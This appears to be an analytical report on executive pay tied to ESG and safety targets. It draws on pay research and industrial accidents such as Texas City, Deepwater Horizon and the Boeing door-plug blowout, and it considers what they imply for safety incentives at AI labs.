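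Other boards rely on judgement. A tenth of Satya Nadella's target bonus at Microsoft in 2022 depended on culture, diversity and sustainability. The board awarded him 165 per cent of the target for that part, or about $1.24 million, partly because Asian, Hispanic and Black employees each made up a larger share of the workforce, though no group's share rose by more than one percentage point. The next year the board awarded him 110 per cent, citing among other reasons layoffs carried out with "a focus on dignity and respect for the impacted employees".

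Shareholders often can't see the target. US rules let a company withhold a target if publishing it would cause competitive harm, and the chip company AMD used this argument to keep its "strategic milestones" secret. An AI lab could easily make the same argument about its safety tests.

ESG targets had an average weight of 15 per cent within the bonus. The product head in the earlier example would have needed a weight of about 27 per cent to earn more by delaying the launch. The targets averaged 2.5 per cent of the chief executive's total pay when they were in the bonus and 6.8 per cent when they were in long-term awards.

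### How often executives hit their targets

Badawi and Bartlett could classify the bonus results of 247 companies with ESG targets and 479 with financial targets.

| Result | ESG targets | Financial targets |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeded every target | 39% | 42% |
| Met every target, but did not exceed them all | 37% | 2% |
| Missed some targets | 21% | 33% |
| Missed every target | 2% | 22% |

Executives missed all their financial targets at 107 companies, but they missed all their ESG targets at only six. The number of targets can't explain the whole gap, because having more targets makes both hitting them all and missing them all less likely.

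The second row suggests part of the explanation. Profit almost never equals the target exactly, so a company that doesn't beat its profit target has usually missed it. But a board judging a goal such as "improve our culture" can declare that the executive met it.

#### Excellent performance or weak governance?

These results could mean that the executives did excellent work or that their targets were easy. Badawi and Bartlett reasoned that excellent companies should already have had high ESG ratings from outside agencies, and that their ratings should have risen further after a successful year. If weak boards set easy targets, success should be more common at companies where the chief executive is powerful or shareholders dislike how the board sets pay.

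The ratings gave little support to the theory that companies hit their ESG targets through excellent performance. Companies that hit all their targets had not started with better ratings than companies that missed some, and their scores from all three agencies improved no more between 2021 and 2023. In one test, they gained slightly more than the rest of the index, which included companies with no ESG targets. But on the same agency's score, the gain was slightly larger for companies that had an ESG target, whether or not they hit it.

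The evidence for weak governance was mixed. Hitting every ESG target had no clear link to the chief executive's voting power or to company rules that protect managers from shareholders. But when opposition in the shareholders' advisory vote on executive pay was 10 percentage points higher, the company was 4.4 percentage points more likely to have hit all its ESG targets. There was no such link for financial targets. Badawi and Bartlett concluded that weak governance was a better explanation than excellent performance. Their case against excellent performance is stronger than their case for weak governance, which rests mainly on the modest correlation with shareholder opposition.

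Even a well-run board has a reason to set easy targets. Badawi and Bartlett point out that outsiders may take a missed ESG target as a sign that managers don't care about ESG. A lab that missed a published safety target would be in the news, so its board might prefer a target the lab was sure to meet.

Of the 59 companies that missed at least one ESG target, 30 missed one for worker safety, usually an injury rate that they also had to report to the US workplace safety regulator. Safety misses may be the most common partly because many companies have safety targets. But Badawi and Bartlett also found that executives missed fixed numerical targets more often than discretionary ones. Salesforce, for example, published a numerical goal for women in its workforce, while the food company Mondelez reported that it was "at expected progress" on women in leadership without disclosing a numerical target.

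Smaller companies may behave differently. In a 2025 presentation of the same research, Badawi and Bartlett gave early results for 1,719 companies outside the S&P 500. Only about 24 per cent used ESG targets, and their executives met them less often. Companies in financial trouble were more likely to have such targets but less likely to pay out on them. Badawi and Bartlett call this tentative evidence against greenwashing, the practice of looking responsible without changing anything.

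### The case against ESG pay

In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) argue that even people who care deeply about workers, customers and the environment should oppose the spread of ESG-based pay. They read the 2020 pay plans of 97 of the largest American companies and found ESG targets at 52.6 per cent of them. Only 27.4 per cent of the companies with targets disclosed how much weight the targets carried. Most of the disclosed weights were between 1.5 and 3 per cent of the chief executive's pay, and the largest, at the electricity company Southern, was 12.5 per cent.

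A board could easily raise these weights, but Bebchuk and Tallarita think that would make matters worse. A company can reward only a few of the things its stakeholders care about. Most of the companies with ESG targets rewarded progress on diversity and many rewarded fewer injuries, but none rewarded its chief executive for raising wages or making jobs more secure. A larger bonus for the measured goals would draw more effort away from the others, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

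They consider it an even bigger problem that outsiders can't check the results. Shareholders can compare this year's profit with last year's or with a competitor's. To judge an ESG bonus, they would need to know the target, the result and enough background to tell whether the target was hard to meet. Almost no company disclosed all three. Chief executives influence their boards, so they may be able to collect nearly guaranteed bonuses in the name of a good cause.

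An AI lab would have the same problem, since few outsiders could tell whether finishing 95 per cent of its planned safety tests was an achievement. But this is as much a reason to publish and audit the figures as to drop the bonus. Bebchuk and Tallarita, like Jensen, would leave governments to protect outsiders, which helps only if governments act in time.

### Evidence that ESG pay works

Other researchers have found improvements after companies adopt ESG pay. In *Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria*, Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) followed S&P 500 companies from 2004 to 2013. After companies tied pay to social or environmental goals, they released fewer toxic chemicals, filed a larger share of green patents and started more social and environmental programmes. Their market value also rose relative to their assets. The effects were larger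 where pay tied to these goals made up more of total pay, which supports the view that small weights are part of the problem.

Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2023), in *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance*, studied a much larger sample of 4,395 companies in 21 countries. Including ESG targets of any kind in executive pay had no statistically significant link to a company's direct carbon emissions, but targets specifically for carbon were associated with a fall in emissions. For a lab, this suggests that a bonus for "responsible AI" may do much less than a bonus for reducing a particular harm.

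Unlike Flammer and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues found no sign that tying executive pay to ESG targets improved financial results. They also disagree with Bebchuk and Tallarita, because they found that companies with these targets did not overpay their chief executives and had more independent directors.

Investors also seem to pay some attention to carbon targets in executive pay. According to *Feet to the Fire*, a Stanford review of this research, Desai, Lam, Li and Rajgopal found that shareholders of oil and gas companies reacted badly to new targets for cutting carbon, but less badly when the companies tied executive pay to them. Perhaps the pay link convinced shareholders that managers had a workable plan. Shareholders may also have assumed that executives would not risk their own bonuses on a target that was hard to meet.

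#### What the studies can show about cause

None of these studies assigned ESG pay to companies at random. A board that already plans to close a coal plant can add a carbon target to the chief executive's bonus, knowing emissions will fall anyway. Comparing each company with its own past, as Flammer's and Cohen's teams did, removes the effect of lasting differences between companies. But if a board changed its pay plan and its environmental plans at the same time, this comparison can't separate their effects.

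Flammer and colleagues tried to solve this with an instrumental variable, something that makes companies more likely to adopt ESG pay for reasons unrelated to their own plans. They used state laws that allow directors to consider the interests of people other than shareholders. If such a law makes ESG pay more common and pollution then falls, the pay may be the reason. But the method works only if the law affects pollution through pay alone. The law might also encourage directors to approve a cleaner factory without changing anyone's bonus.

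ESG ratings are also hard to interpret. A rating may rise because a company has published more policies, or even because the agency gives credit for ESG pay itself. In Cohen and colleagues' study, adopting a carbon target was associated with a higher rating from one agency and a lower rating from another. The fall in emissions is better evidence because it doesn't depend on an agency's opinion.

### Weaker rewards for financial results

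ESG pay may work partly by weakening executives' financial incentives. Agarwal, Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation*, studied 5,671 executives at 735 American companies. They estimated that a 1 per cent rise in the share price would increase the payout from each financial measure in an executive's share and option awards by an average of $23,560. After a company added ESG measures, that amount fell by about $4,600, or 20 per cent, while total pay stayed about the same. Adding another financial measure had no such effect.

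Holmstrom and Milgrom would recommend this cut if the new task is hard to measure and competes with the old ones for time. The cut is also evidence against the idea that executives use ESG targets to pad their pay. But the benefits seem small. In *The Hidden Trade-Off in ESG Incentives*, Gómez (2025) estimates that a cut of this size is associated with a rise of 0.3 points in an ESG rating that averages about 60.

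Gómez advises boards that want to keep executives' financial incentives strong to choose ESG measures that are easy to quantify and matter to profits, because adding these did not detectably weaken the financial rewards. This advice is sensible for shareholders, but an AI lab that followed it would leave out the risk of catastrophe. The lab might even need weaker growth incentives, though changing new awards would not affect the founders' existing shares.

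### Fixed weights and discretion

A company can fix a target's weight in advance or let the board decide at the end of the year how much the target counts. Efing, Kampkoetter and colleagues call these binding and discretionary measures in *Are ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation All Hat and No Cattle?* They studied 674 executives at 73 large European companies from 2013 to 2020. Binding measures unrelated to ESG accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the executives' short-term bonuses, and binding ESG measures accounted for 1 per cent.

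This is much less than the weight of ESG measures of both kinds, which averaged just under 5 per cent of performance-linked pay. Executives whose pay depended more on ESG also had steadier pay, possibly because their ESG goals were easier to meet. Nadella's security bonus may have the same weakness.

Companies also seem to give ESG targets to the most visible executives rather than the most relevant. Heads of human resources were no more likely than chief executives to have workforce targets, and chief technology officers often had fewer environmental targets than their chief executives. A lab would make the same mistake if it gave a safety target to its chief executive but not to the head of the product team that decides when a model is ready.

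Some safety targets may work better with discretion than as binding commitments. *Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance* (2024) distinguishes explicit schemes from implicit ones, which leave more unstated. Implicit schemes worked for goals with less precise measures, such as engagement with local communities, and could even do better than explicit schemes, but they did not work for goals that are easy to measure. A lab might therefore use a fixed formula for the rate of harmful medical advice and rely on judgement for how well a team investigated an unfamiliar danger.

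### Several measures or one

Suppose a lab manager's bonus depends on the score from the lab's only safety test, and she can make only one of two fixes. Fix A would prevent 100 serious harms, and fix B would prevent 40. But the test contains many questions of the kind that B handles, so A would raise the score by 30 points and B by 60. If she knows this and wants her bonus, she will choose B.

Now the lab adds two tests, built by different people in different ways. A would raise their scores by 110 and 100 points, and B by 30 and 45. If the bonus depends on the average of all three tests, the manager chooses A, because it raises the average by 80 points and B raises it by only 45. She still cares only about the score, but the average is a better guide to the harm than the first test alone.

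Chaigneau and Sahuguet, in *Executive compensation with environmental and social performance*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, a manager decides how much to invest in a social goal. Her score is the amount she invests multiplied by the sum of its true benefit per dollar and an error. She can predict how the score will respond, so she invests too much when the error is positive and too little when it is negative. Averaging several scores partly cancels the errors if they are independent and of the same typical size. With four scores, the typical error in the average is half as large, and as the number of scores grows, the manager's choices approach the ones the board wants.

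An extra score can also make things worse if it is much less accurate than the first and tends to be wrong in the same direction. In Chaigneau and Sahuguet's numerical example, when the correlation between the two scores' errors is 0.54, the second score does harm if its typical error is more than about a third larger than the first's. This happens because investors react to the second score and the manager's pay depends partly on the share price, so the board can't prevent the harm by leaving that score out of the bonus.

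This is an argument against replacing all ESG ratings with one harmonised rating, unless the new one is much more accurate. It is compatible with Badawi and Bartlett's evidence, which favours standard measures, because the two address different kinds of manipulation. A standard definition stops executives from choosing an easy target or changing how they count, while several independent measures make it harder to raise the score without doing what it is supposed to reward. A lab could get both protections by using several tests and fixing the rules for each before the year begins.

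The hard part is making the tests independent. Three tests written by the same team will probably share the team's blind spots, and averaging their results will not reveal a danger that nobody on the team thought of.

The model also predicts that a board will use explicit social targets only if it wants more social investment than the share price already rewards. So a lab's directors would have no reason to offer a safety bonus if they believed that safety always pays for itself. Offering a serious one means accepting that safety will sometimes cost shareholders money.

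### The retreat from ESG pay

The use of ESG targets in executive pay had declined once before, during the financial crisis. Flammer and colleagues' figures show that the share of S&P 500 companies using them fell from 28.5 per cent in 2008 to 22.7 per cent in 2009, and did not pass its 2008 level until 2013. Changes in the index's membership may explain some of the drop, but the timing suggests that boards are more willing to give up these targets when money is short.

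The latest retreat has been more political. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that companies were dropping diversity targets from bonus plans under pressure from conservatives. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal contractors to certify that they ran no unlawful diversity programmes, which gave many large companies a legal reason to reconsider such targets. That June, Badawi and Bartlett told an academic audience that ESG pay "is (was?) pervasive" at large American companies. Nadella's 2025 bonus categories no longer included diversity or sustainability by name, though the board may still have considered them under culture.

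It is harder to say how many companies have dropped ESG pay altogether, because Badawi and Bartlett's count and Agarwal and colleagues' data both stop in 2023, before most of the backlash. A count of companies with ESG pay would also miss companies that keep a target in name but make it vaguer.

Agarwal and colleagues show that when a company removes ESG measures from its executive pay plan, the rewards for financial results rise by about as much as they fell when the company added the measures. A lab that dropped its safety bonus might therefore also strengthen its executives' incentives for growth.

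Outside pressure helped to spread ESG pay. Cohen and colleagues found that companies were more likely to have it after one of the three largest asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, had engaged with them. A target that a board adopts to please investors may not last once investors lose interest. But Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model predicts that if directors themselves care about social goals, they should rely more on explicit targets when investors stop rewarding those goals, because the share price no longer gives executives an incentive to pursue them.

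A voluntary safety measure at a lab would depend on the lab's directors in the same way, and they would be most likely to drop it when a rival was ahead or money was running out. Anthropic, for instance, could make this harder by requiring its trustees' consent to drop the measure.

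## Safety indicators and safety bonuses in hazardous industries

The ESG targets that large companies missed most often were for worker safety, which they usually measured with an injury rate. That measure is sensible for a warehouse, but at an oil refinery the accident that could kill the most people is an explosion, and an injury rate is a very poor indicator of how likely one is.

Engineers therefore treat process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks) separately from personal safety, and a site can be good at one and bad at the other. Handrails and seat belts help with personal safety, while process safety depends on sound pipes, working alarms and trained operators.

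### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid spilled out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling vehicle probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Most of the victims did not need to be near the unit during the restart, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report.

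In July 2004, the refinery's managers told a visiting BP executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". Three people died in accidents at the refinery that year, but the official US injury rate leaves out deaths.

Other figures were much worse. Leaks and other accidental releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Amoco, the previous owner, and then BP had cut the refinery's capital spending by 84 per cent between 1992 and 2000. In 2004 the managers set a goal of spending less on maintenance because a benchmarking firm's data showed that similar refineries spent less. Some of the refinery's higher spending was on emergency repairs to equipment that had broken down.

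In 2003 and 2004, cost measures determined 50 per cent of the site's bonus, and the injury rate, the only safety measure, determined 10 per cent. Managers also had individual performance contracts, in which health, safety and the environment together usually counted for less than 20 per cent. These contracts covered deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents but not process safety. Giving the injury rate a larger weight in the bonus would not have fixed this omission, because managers would have had even more reason to prevent falls instead of dealing with corroded pipes.

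The refinery's process safety staff did track better measures, such as overdue equipment inspections and the share of follow-up tasks from safety reviews that had been completed. That share fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004, against a target of 90. The process safety manager said that it had fallen since 2003, when BP removed the measure from the bonus formula. This is some evidence that paying for a leading indicator had worked. But budgets were also tight in those years, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that staff often ticked off safety tasks they had not done, so the 2002 figure may have been too high.

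The injury rate also influenced BP's refining executives in London, who considered intervening at Texas City but decided against it because the rate had improved. They had plenty of other information. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 of the refinery's employees in late 2004 found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". They explained that injuries counted for or against managers immediately, whereas the results of neglecting equipment might appear "on someone else's watch". On March 15, 2005, a safety plan for the site warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. On March 17, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that their safety performance so far that year might be the best ever.

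A second inquiry, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) found serious weaknesses at every one and concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of good process safety.

The two inquiries differ on how far budget cuts were to blame. Baker and colleagues, whose terms of reference excluded assigning blame, could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld funds from safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed the cuts much more directly. In late 2004, after the three deaths, BP's executives asked for another 25 per cent cut, and the refinery's manager won back less than half of it. A better indicator might have been enough if BP's leaders simply misunderstood the danger. But if they understood it and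 cut the budget anyway, the bonus plan's heavy weight on cost was a bigger problem than the choice of safety measure. The evidence suggests that some people misunderstood the danger and others understood it but cut the budget anyway.

The workplace safety regulator, OSHA, also used injury rates to choose which sites to inspect. CBS News reported that this practice had drawn attention away from rare catastrophes. OSHA had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

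### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP was in charge of the well, but Transocean, the world's largest offshore drilling contractor, owned the rig and employed nine of the workers who died. A year later, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, as measured by its two safety statistics. Gilbert and Tracy (2011), in *“2010 Safest Year In Company History” Says Transocean*, reported that Transocean's executives had received two-thirds of their target safety bonus.

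After the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked the company to explain, Transocean (2011) described the formula in detail. Safety made up 25 per cent of the target bonus, split equally between two rates. The first was the number of injuries and deaths per 200,000 hours worked, so a cut that needed stitches counted as much as a death. The second gave each incident points for how badly it could have hurt someone, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death.

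The injury rate for 2010 was 0.74, slightly worse than the target of 0.73, for a payout of 95.2 per cent of the target amount. The severity rate was 35.4, better than the target of 38, for a payout of 134.8 per cent. The two payouts averaged 115 per cent, so the formula would have paid the executives more than their target safety bonus in the year of the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. If Transocean's staff worked 40 million hours that year, as 20,000 full-time employees would, a severity rate of 35.4 would mean about 7,080 points across the company. Even if each of the nine employees' deaths added 30 points, together they would account for only 270, or about 4 per cent of the total. A modest fall in minor accidents on other rigs could offset them. The oil spill added nothing, because the formula covered only harm to workers.

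The chief executive recommended paying nothing for the injury rate, and the board's pay committee agreed, which left a safety payout of 67.4 per cent. The executives received nothing for the financial measure, so safety made up more than a third of their bonuses. The chief executive had a target bonus of $900,000 and received about $150,000 for safety. His share award for the year had a target value of $5.4 million. *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* (Dittrick) reports that, after the press coverage, senior executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

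The committee had been much harsher before. In 2008 it paid nothing for safety, mainly because workers had died. In 2009, after fatal accidents in four regions, it cancelled the executives' entire annual bonus. The executives went into 2010 knowing that deaths could cost them the whole bonus, and the rig still exploded. Such a penalty gives executives a strong reason to prevent deaths but doesn't show them where the next ones will come from. The size of the penalty was also unpredictable, since the worst accident in the three years led to the smallest cut.

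### How much of an injury rate is luck

Before the committee stepped in, Transocean's formula had cut the injury-rate payout by almost 5 percentage points because the rate was 0.74 instead of 0.73. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) explains why a difference this small means nothing. TRIR, or total recordable incident rate, is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year.

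If each hour of work carries a tiny, independent chance of an injury, the number of injuries in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for rare events that don't affect one another. A company with 100 workers and a true rate of one injury a year will have no injuries in 37 per cent of years, one in 37 per cent, two in 18 per cent and more than two in 8 per cent. Its count could therefore fall from two injuries to none even if the company had changed nothing.

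The table shows three of their examples. The last column gives the range of true rates that is reasonably consistent with each record.

| Injuries | Hours worked | Recorded rate | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 1.0 | 0.18 to 5.66 |
| 7 | 980,000 | 1.4 | 0.69 to 2.95 |
| 24 | 6,000,000 | 0.8 | 0.54 to 1.19 |

The second company looks almost twice as dangerous as the third, but there isn't enough data to show that their risks differ. To report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or a year of work by 150,000 full-time employees. Two decimal places would take about 30 billion hours.

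The same method shows how much payouts under Transocean's formula could depend on luck. With 40 million hours and a true rate of 0.74, the company would expect 148 injuries a year, but in 19 years out of 20 the count would fall between about 124 and 172, giving a recorded rate between 0.62 and 0.86. On Transocean's scale, a rate of 0.62 gives a payout of about 175 per cent and a rate of 0.86 gives about 55 per cent, with no difference in how safely anyone worked.

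Hallowell and colleagues also report that injury rates had no discernible link to deaths. They say this analysis drew on more than 3 trillion hours of work over 17 years from a group of ten construction companies. That would take 88 million full-time workers, so the figure must be wrong or must include much more than those companies' own staff. The ranges in the table don't depend on it, but the finding about deaths does. SHP's *Safety Metrics* cites contrary evidence from US government research on mining, which used a very large dataset and found that injury figures can predict later deaths. Both findings could be right, because a weak link may show up across thousands of mines and still be useless for setting one manager's bonus for one year.

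The problem gets much worse for catastrophes, where the count is usually zero. An AI lab that has operated for five years without a catastrophe can conclude from its record, with 95 per cent confidence, only that its annual risk is no higher than about 45 per cent. To show from its record alone that the risk was below 1 per cent a year, the lab would need 299 years without a catastrophe.

### Measuring the safeguards

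After accidents like these, regulators and companies looked for indicators more directly tied to the danger. The UK's Health and Safety Executive recommends using leading and lagging indicators in pairs. To choose them, a company first works out how a major accident could happen and which safeguards would stop it. For each safeguard, it decides what result the safeguard should achieve and picks a lagging indicator that would reveal a failure. Then it identifies the parts of the safeguard that must work every time and picks a leading indicator to check them.

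At Texas City, one such safeguard was the alarm that should have warned operators when the tower was too full. BP had not monitored the alarm's repeated faults. It could have tracked both a leading indicator (the share of alarm tests that staff completed on time) and a lagging one (the number of times the liquid passed the safe level without setting off the alarm), because the two are more useful together.

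| Alarm tests on time? | Overfilled without an alarm? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The safeguard seems to be working |
| Yes | Yes | The tests are poor or miss the real fault |
| No | No | The site has been lucky |
| No | Yes | Neglect is already causing failures |

The second row is the most useful for detecting gaming. If staff tick off tests without doing them, the leading indicator will look perfect, but alarms will keep failing. This check only works for safeguards that operators need fairly often, because if the tower nearly overflows only once in ten years, faked tests could go unnoticed for that long.

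#### Four tiers for refineries

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation led to a national standard for process safety indicators in the American oil industry. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, published the standard in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. The main refinery workers' union had left the drafting committee the year before. The standard sorts indicators into four tiers.

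| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences | A leak that kills someone or forces an evacuation |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A smaller leak that injures a worker |
| 3 | Challenges to the safeguards | Pressure rises above the safe limit |
| 4 | How well the site runs its safety systems | Overdue inspections of critical equipment |

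Releases also count in the first two tiers if they exceed set quantities within an hour, even if nobody gets hurt. This is much better than counting only injuries, because a large leak is a serious warning even if it doesn't ignite.

Events in the lower tiers are more common, so they give a site more data, but they are only useful if they can lead to the accidents in the top tier. Rising pressure, unlike a sprained ankle, can lead to an explosion. Companies publish data on tiers 1 and 2 but mostly keep tiers 3 and 4 private, partly because each site defines these differently. Outsiders therefore see past accidents but not overdue inspections.

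#### Colours and inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has combined indicators with inspections since 2000. Plant operators report the indicators every quarter, and the NRC rates each one green, white, yellow or red. One indicator is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. Up to three is green, more than three is white, more than six is yellow and more than 25 is red. Inspectors rate the problems they find on the same scale, based on how much each adds to the risk of a serious accident.

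The NRC doesn't average the colours, so a plant can't make up for a yellow in one area with greens in the others. As bad colours become more numerous or more serious, the NRC inspects the plant more and can eventually order it to shut down. It also stations inspectors permanently at every plant. They can notice when an indicator discourages the behaviour it is supposed to protect. For example, if emergency shutdowns count against a plant, an operator who is unsure whether to shut down the reactor has a reason to wait.

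Even so, this system missed one of the worst safety failures at an American reactor in decades. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid from the cooling water had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the water. The US Government Accountability Office later found that the NRC had considered the plant's operator a good performer because its inspections and assessments had given it an inaccurate picture. The inspectors had not looked in the right place, and no indicator measured the condition of the lid.

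### What safety bonuses do to people

Even with better indicators, companies still have to decide whether to tie pay to them. *Risky Rewards* (Hopkins and Maslen) studied bonus arrangements at eleven oil, gas, chemical and mining companies. Interviewees were uncomfortable with the idea that money might affect decisions about safety. But *Paying Bonuses for Safety* (Maslen and Hopkins, 2014) concludes that bonuses do change priorities, and not only because people want money. People also want approval and to feel that they are contributing something valuable, and they can see from a bonus what their bosses value.

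If that is right, a modest safety bonus could influence a lab's engineers more than its cash value suggests. It could also do more damage if it rewards the wrong thing, as at Texas City. But the evidence comes from interviews and company documents, so it shows that bonuses affect what people pay attention to but doesn't show that they prevent explosions.

Hopkins and Maslen propose paying senior executives more when there are fewer incidents, because executives control budgets and can pay for repairs. They would instead reward workers for reporting bad news, because workers see problems first and can easily hide them. Judith Hackitt, who then chaired the UK's Health and Safety Executive, said of their book that hazardous industries still had "a very long way to go" in developing meaningful indicators of process safety. She also pointed to the conflict in tying pay, which almost always focuses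 on the short term, to a long-term problem.

#### Hidden injuries

One problem with this division is that executives can pressure the workers who report to them. The *CSRA Annual Safety in Practice Report* (Oguz Erkal, Bowley and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the same research alliance that published Hallowell's paper, found that 24 of 72 companies tied some pay to safety, and 21 of those used the total injury rate. Most of the bonuses went to managers and executives, but the companies said that frontline workers became afraid to report injuries when their leaders' pay was at stake. Some managers tried to get an injury reclassified so that it would not count, instead of finding out why it had happened.

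OSHA has warned since 2012 that rewards for going without injuries can discourage reporting, especially when a whole team loses its prize because one member gets hurt. The injured worker then has to choose between reporting the injury and keeping colleagues' goodwill.

Companies in the survey also said these bonuses made leaders pay attention and brought in money for prevention, such as hiring athletic trainers to reduce muscle injuries. Only five of the 24 saw no advantage in them.

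Oguz Erkal and colleagues also found that recorded injury rates rose by about 30 per cent on average after companies accepted the case against the injury rate and considered other measures. One company that stopped paying bonuses based on the rate had a large increase in reported injuries. The researchers suggest that people had started reporting more honestly, which is plausible, but they accept that they haven't shown the cause. In the same report, they treat a 43 per cent fall in the injury rate at companies that adopted a tool for spotting hazards as a sign that the tool worked. But if better reporting can raise the rate, worse reporting could also explain the fall. Someone would have to compare the injury records with an independent source, such as hospital records, to find out.

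#### Quotas for reporting hazards

Rewarding workers for reports also has problems. For *Practices, preferences, and understandings of rewarding to improve safety in high-risk industries* (2022), Houette and Mueller-Hirth interviewed 41 people at eight sites run by one oil and gas services company in Malaysia, Mexico and Oman. Workers filled in cards about hazards and safe or unsafe behaviour, and the best cards earned prizes such as watches, backpacks and shopping vouchers.

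One offshore platform with about 50 workers had a target of 200 cards a month. Workers copied one another's cards so often that the company replaced the shared target with individual ones. At several sites, safety staff complained that they received plenty of cards but few good ones. Some cards were about someone wiping up spilled water. Supervisors sometimes filled in cards for workers who couldn't read or didn't speak English. Even head office employees had to submit one card each quarter, although the dangers there were minor, such as steam from the kettle.

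Managers defended the quotas as a first step to get people talking about safety before the company worked on quality. This may be true. The researchers did not measure accidents, so they can't show whether the cards prevented any. One office replaced the paper cards with an app that showed workers what had happened to their reports. People generally preferred the app, and it reduced pointless submissions. For a lab that wants staff to report dangerous model behaviour, replying to every report may therefore be more useful than giving a prize for the most reports.

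Every interviewee outside management wanted rewards for teams instead of individuals, because safe work depends on the whole crew. Managers tended to prefer competition. Someone from the company was at the sites during the research, which may have made workers less frank. A team reward for good reports would avoid the peer pressure that comes with a team reward for zero injuries.

### PG&E

In 2019 California made executive pay part of its response to wildfires. The electricity company PG&E had gone bankrupt that January, after its equipment started several fires, including one that killed 85 people in and around the town of Paradise. A state law, AB 1054, set up a fund to help utilities pay for future fires and created an annual safety certificate, which gives a utility better legal protection if its power lines start a fire.

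To get the certificate, a utility must pay its executives in a way that promotes safety as a priority, using "measurable and enforceable" metrics. The law suggests, but doesn't require, basing all incentive pay on safety or cancelling all of it if the utility causes a catastrophic fire that kills someone. Unlike boards with voluntary ESG targets, the utility's board has a financial reason to adopt a serious scheme, because the certificate is worth a lot of money to shareholders.

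PG&E's record since then is mixed. Its equipment started a fire that killed four people in 2020 and another that burned nearly a million acres in 2021. The company's new chief executive received more than $50 million for 2021, mostly in shares awarded for joining. In 2021 PG&E began setting power lines in dangerous areas to switch off within a tenth of a second if something touched them. Customers had more power cuts, but PG&E reported that these lines started 68 per cent fewer fires in 2022 than the average for 2018 to 2020.

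The number of fires that power lines start is a good safety measure. Every disaster of this kind begins as a small fire, and there are many small fires each year, so luck affects their count less than it affects the number of disasters. But the fall in fires can't all be credited to the pay rules, because the same law required detailed fire prevention plans, and the company also faced new inspections, criminal convictions and the threat of another bankruptcy.

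Leading indicators can also be falsified, as happened at PG&E. The company has to mark buried gas pipes before anyone digs near them, usually within two working days. In 2018 the state regulator reported that staff had falsified records for years to make late jobs look on time. The company had too few people for the work, and supervisors were pressing them to avoid late jobs. An independent check of a small sample of records against what excavators remembered might have exposed this much sooner.

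### Boeing

In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Workers had removed it at the factory for a repair and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing's bonus plan already covered quality and safety, but only as part of the operational goals that determined a quarter of the bonus, while financial results determined the rest.

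That March, Boeing told employees that safety and quality would determine 60 per cent of the annual bonus score in its commercial aircraft division. The defence and services divisions kept their 75 per cent weight on financial results, but the remaining 25 per cent would now depend entirely on safety and quality. A 60 per cent weight is unusually large. Applied to the product head's bonus, it would be enough to make delaying a flawed launch pay more than going ahead with it.

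Boeing also agreed with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on six measures of production quality, including the hours spent on repairs and the number of unfinished jobs on aircraft as they leave the factory. These are good leading indicators because they measure conditions that can lead to the accident. Someone is more likely to forget the bolts when a repair is done out of the normal order.

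In October 2025 the FAA let Boeing raise production of the 737 MAX from 38 to 42 aircraft a month, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines. This suggests quality had improved. The bonus may have helped, but the FAA's limit on production was probably the stronger incentive. Boeing could not make more money by rushing, because it was not allowed to build more than 38 aircraft a month until the FAA, an outside regulator, raised the limit.

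A bonus plan has to overcome the kind of schedule pressure that the FAA has alleged at Boeing. In 2025 the agency proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations around the time of the accident. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who inspected aircraft on the FAA's behalf to approve one that didn't meet the standards, so that the company could deliver it on time.

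### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI labs share BP's main problem, which is that progress on frequent harms can hide a growing risk of rare ones. People at labs also change jobs often, so someone who skips a test may be in a different job by the time the consequences appear. A lab can pair indicators, as the UK regulator advises. For a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, it could track both the share of planned attacks that testers completed and the number of dangerous answers that got through.

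The comparison between hazardous industries and AI labs is weakest on how well each understands the causes of accidents. Towers at Texas City had overfilled before, and any refinery engineer could explain how an overfilled tower leads to an explosion. Nobody has seen an AI system escape human control and cause a catastrophe, so a lab can't be sure that its indicators measure the steps that would lead to one. Biological weapons are an easier case, because experts know many of the steps in making them and can test whether a model helps with each.

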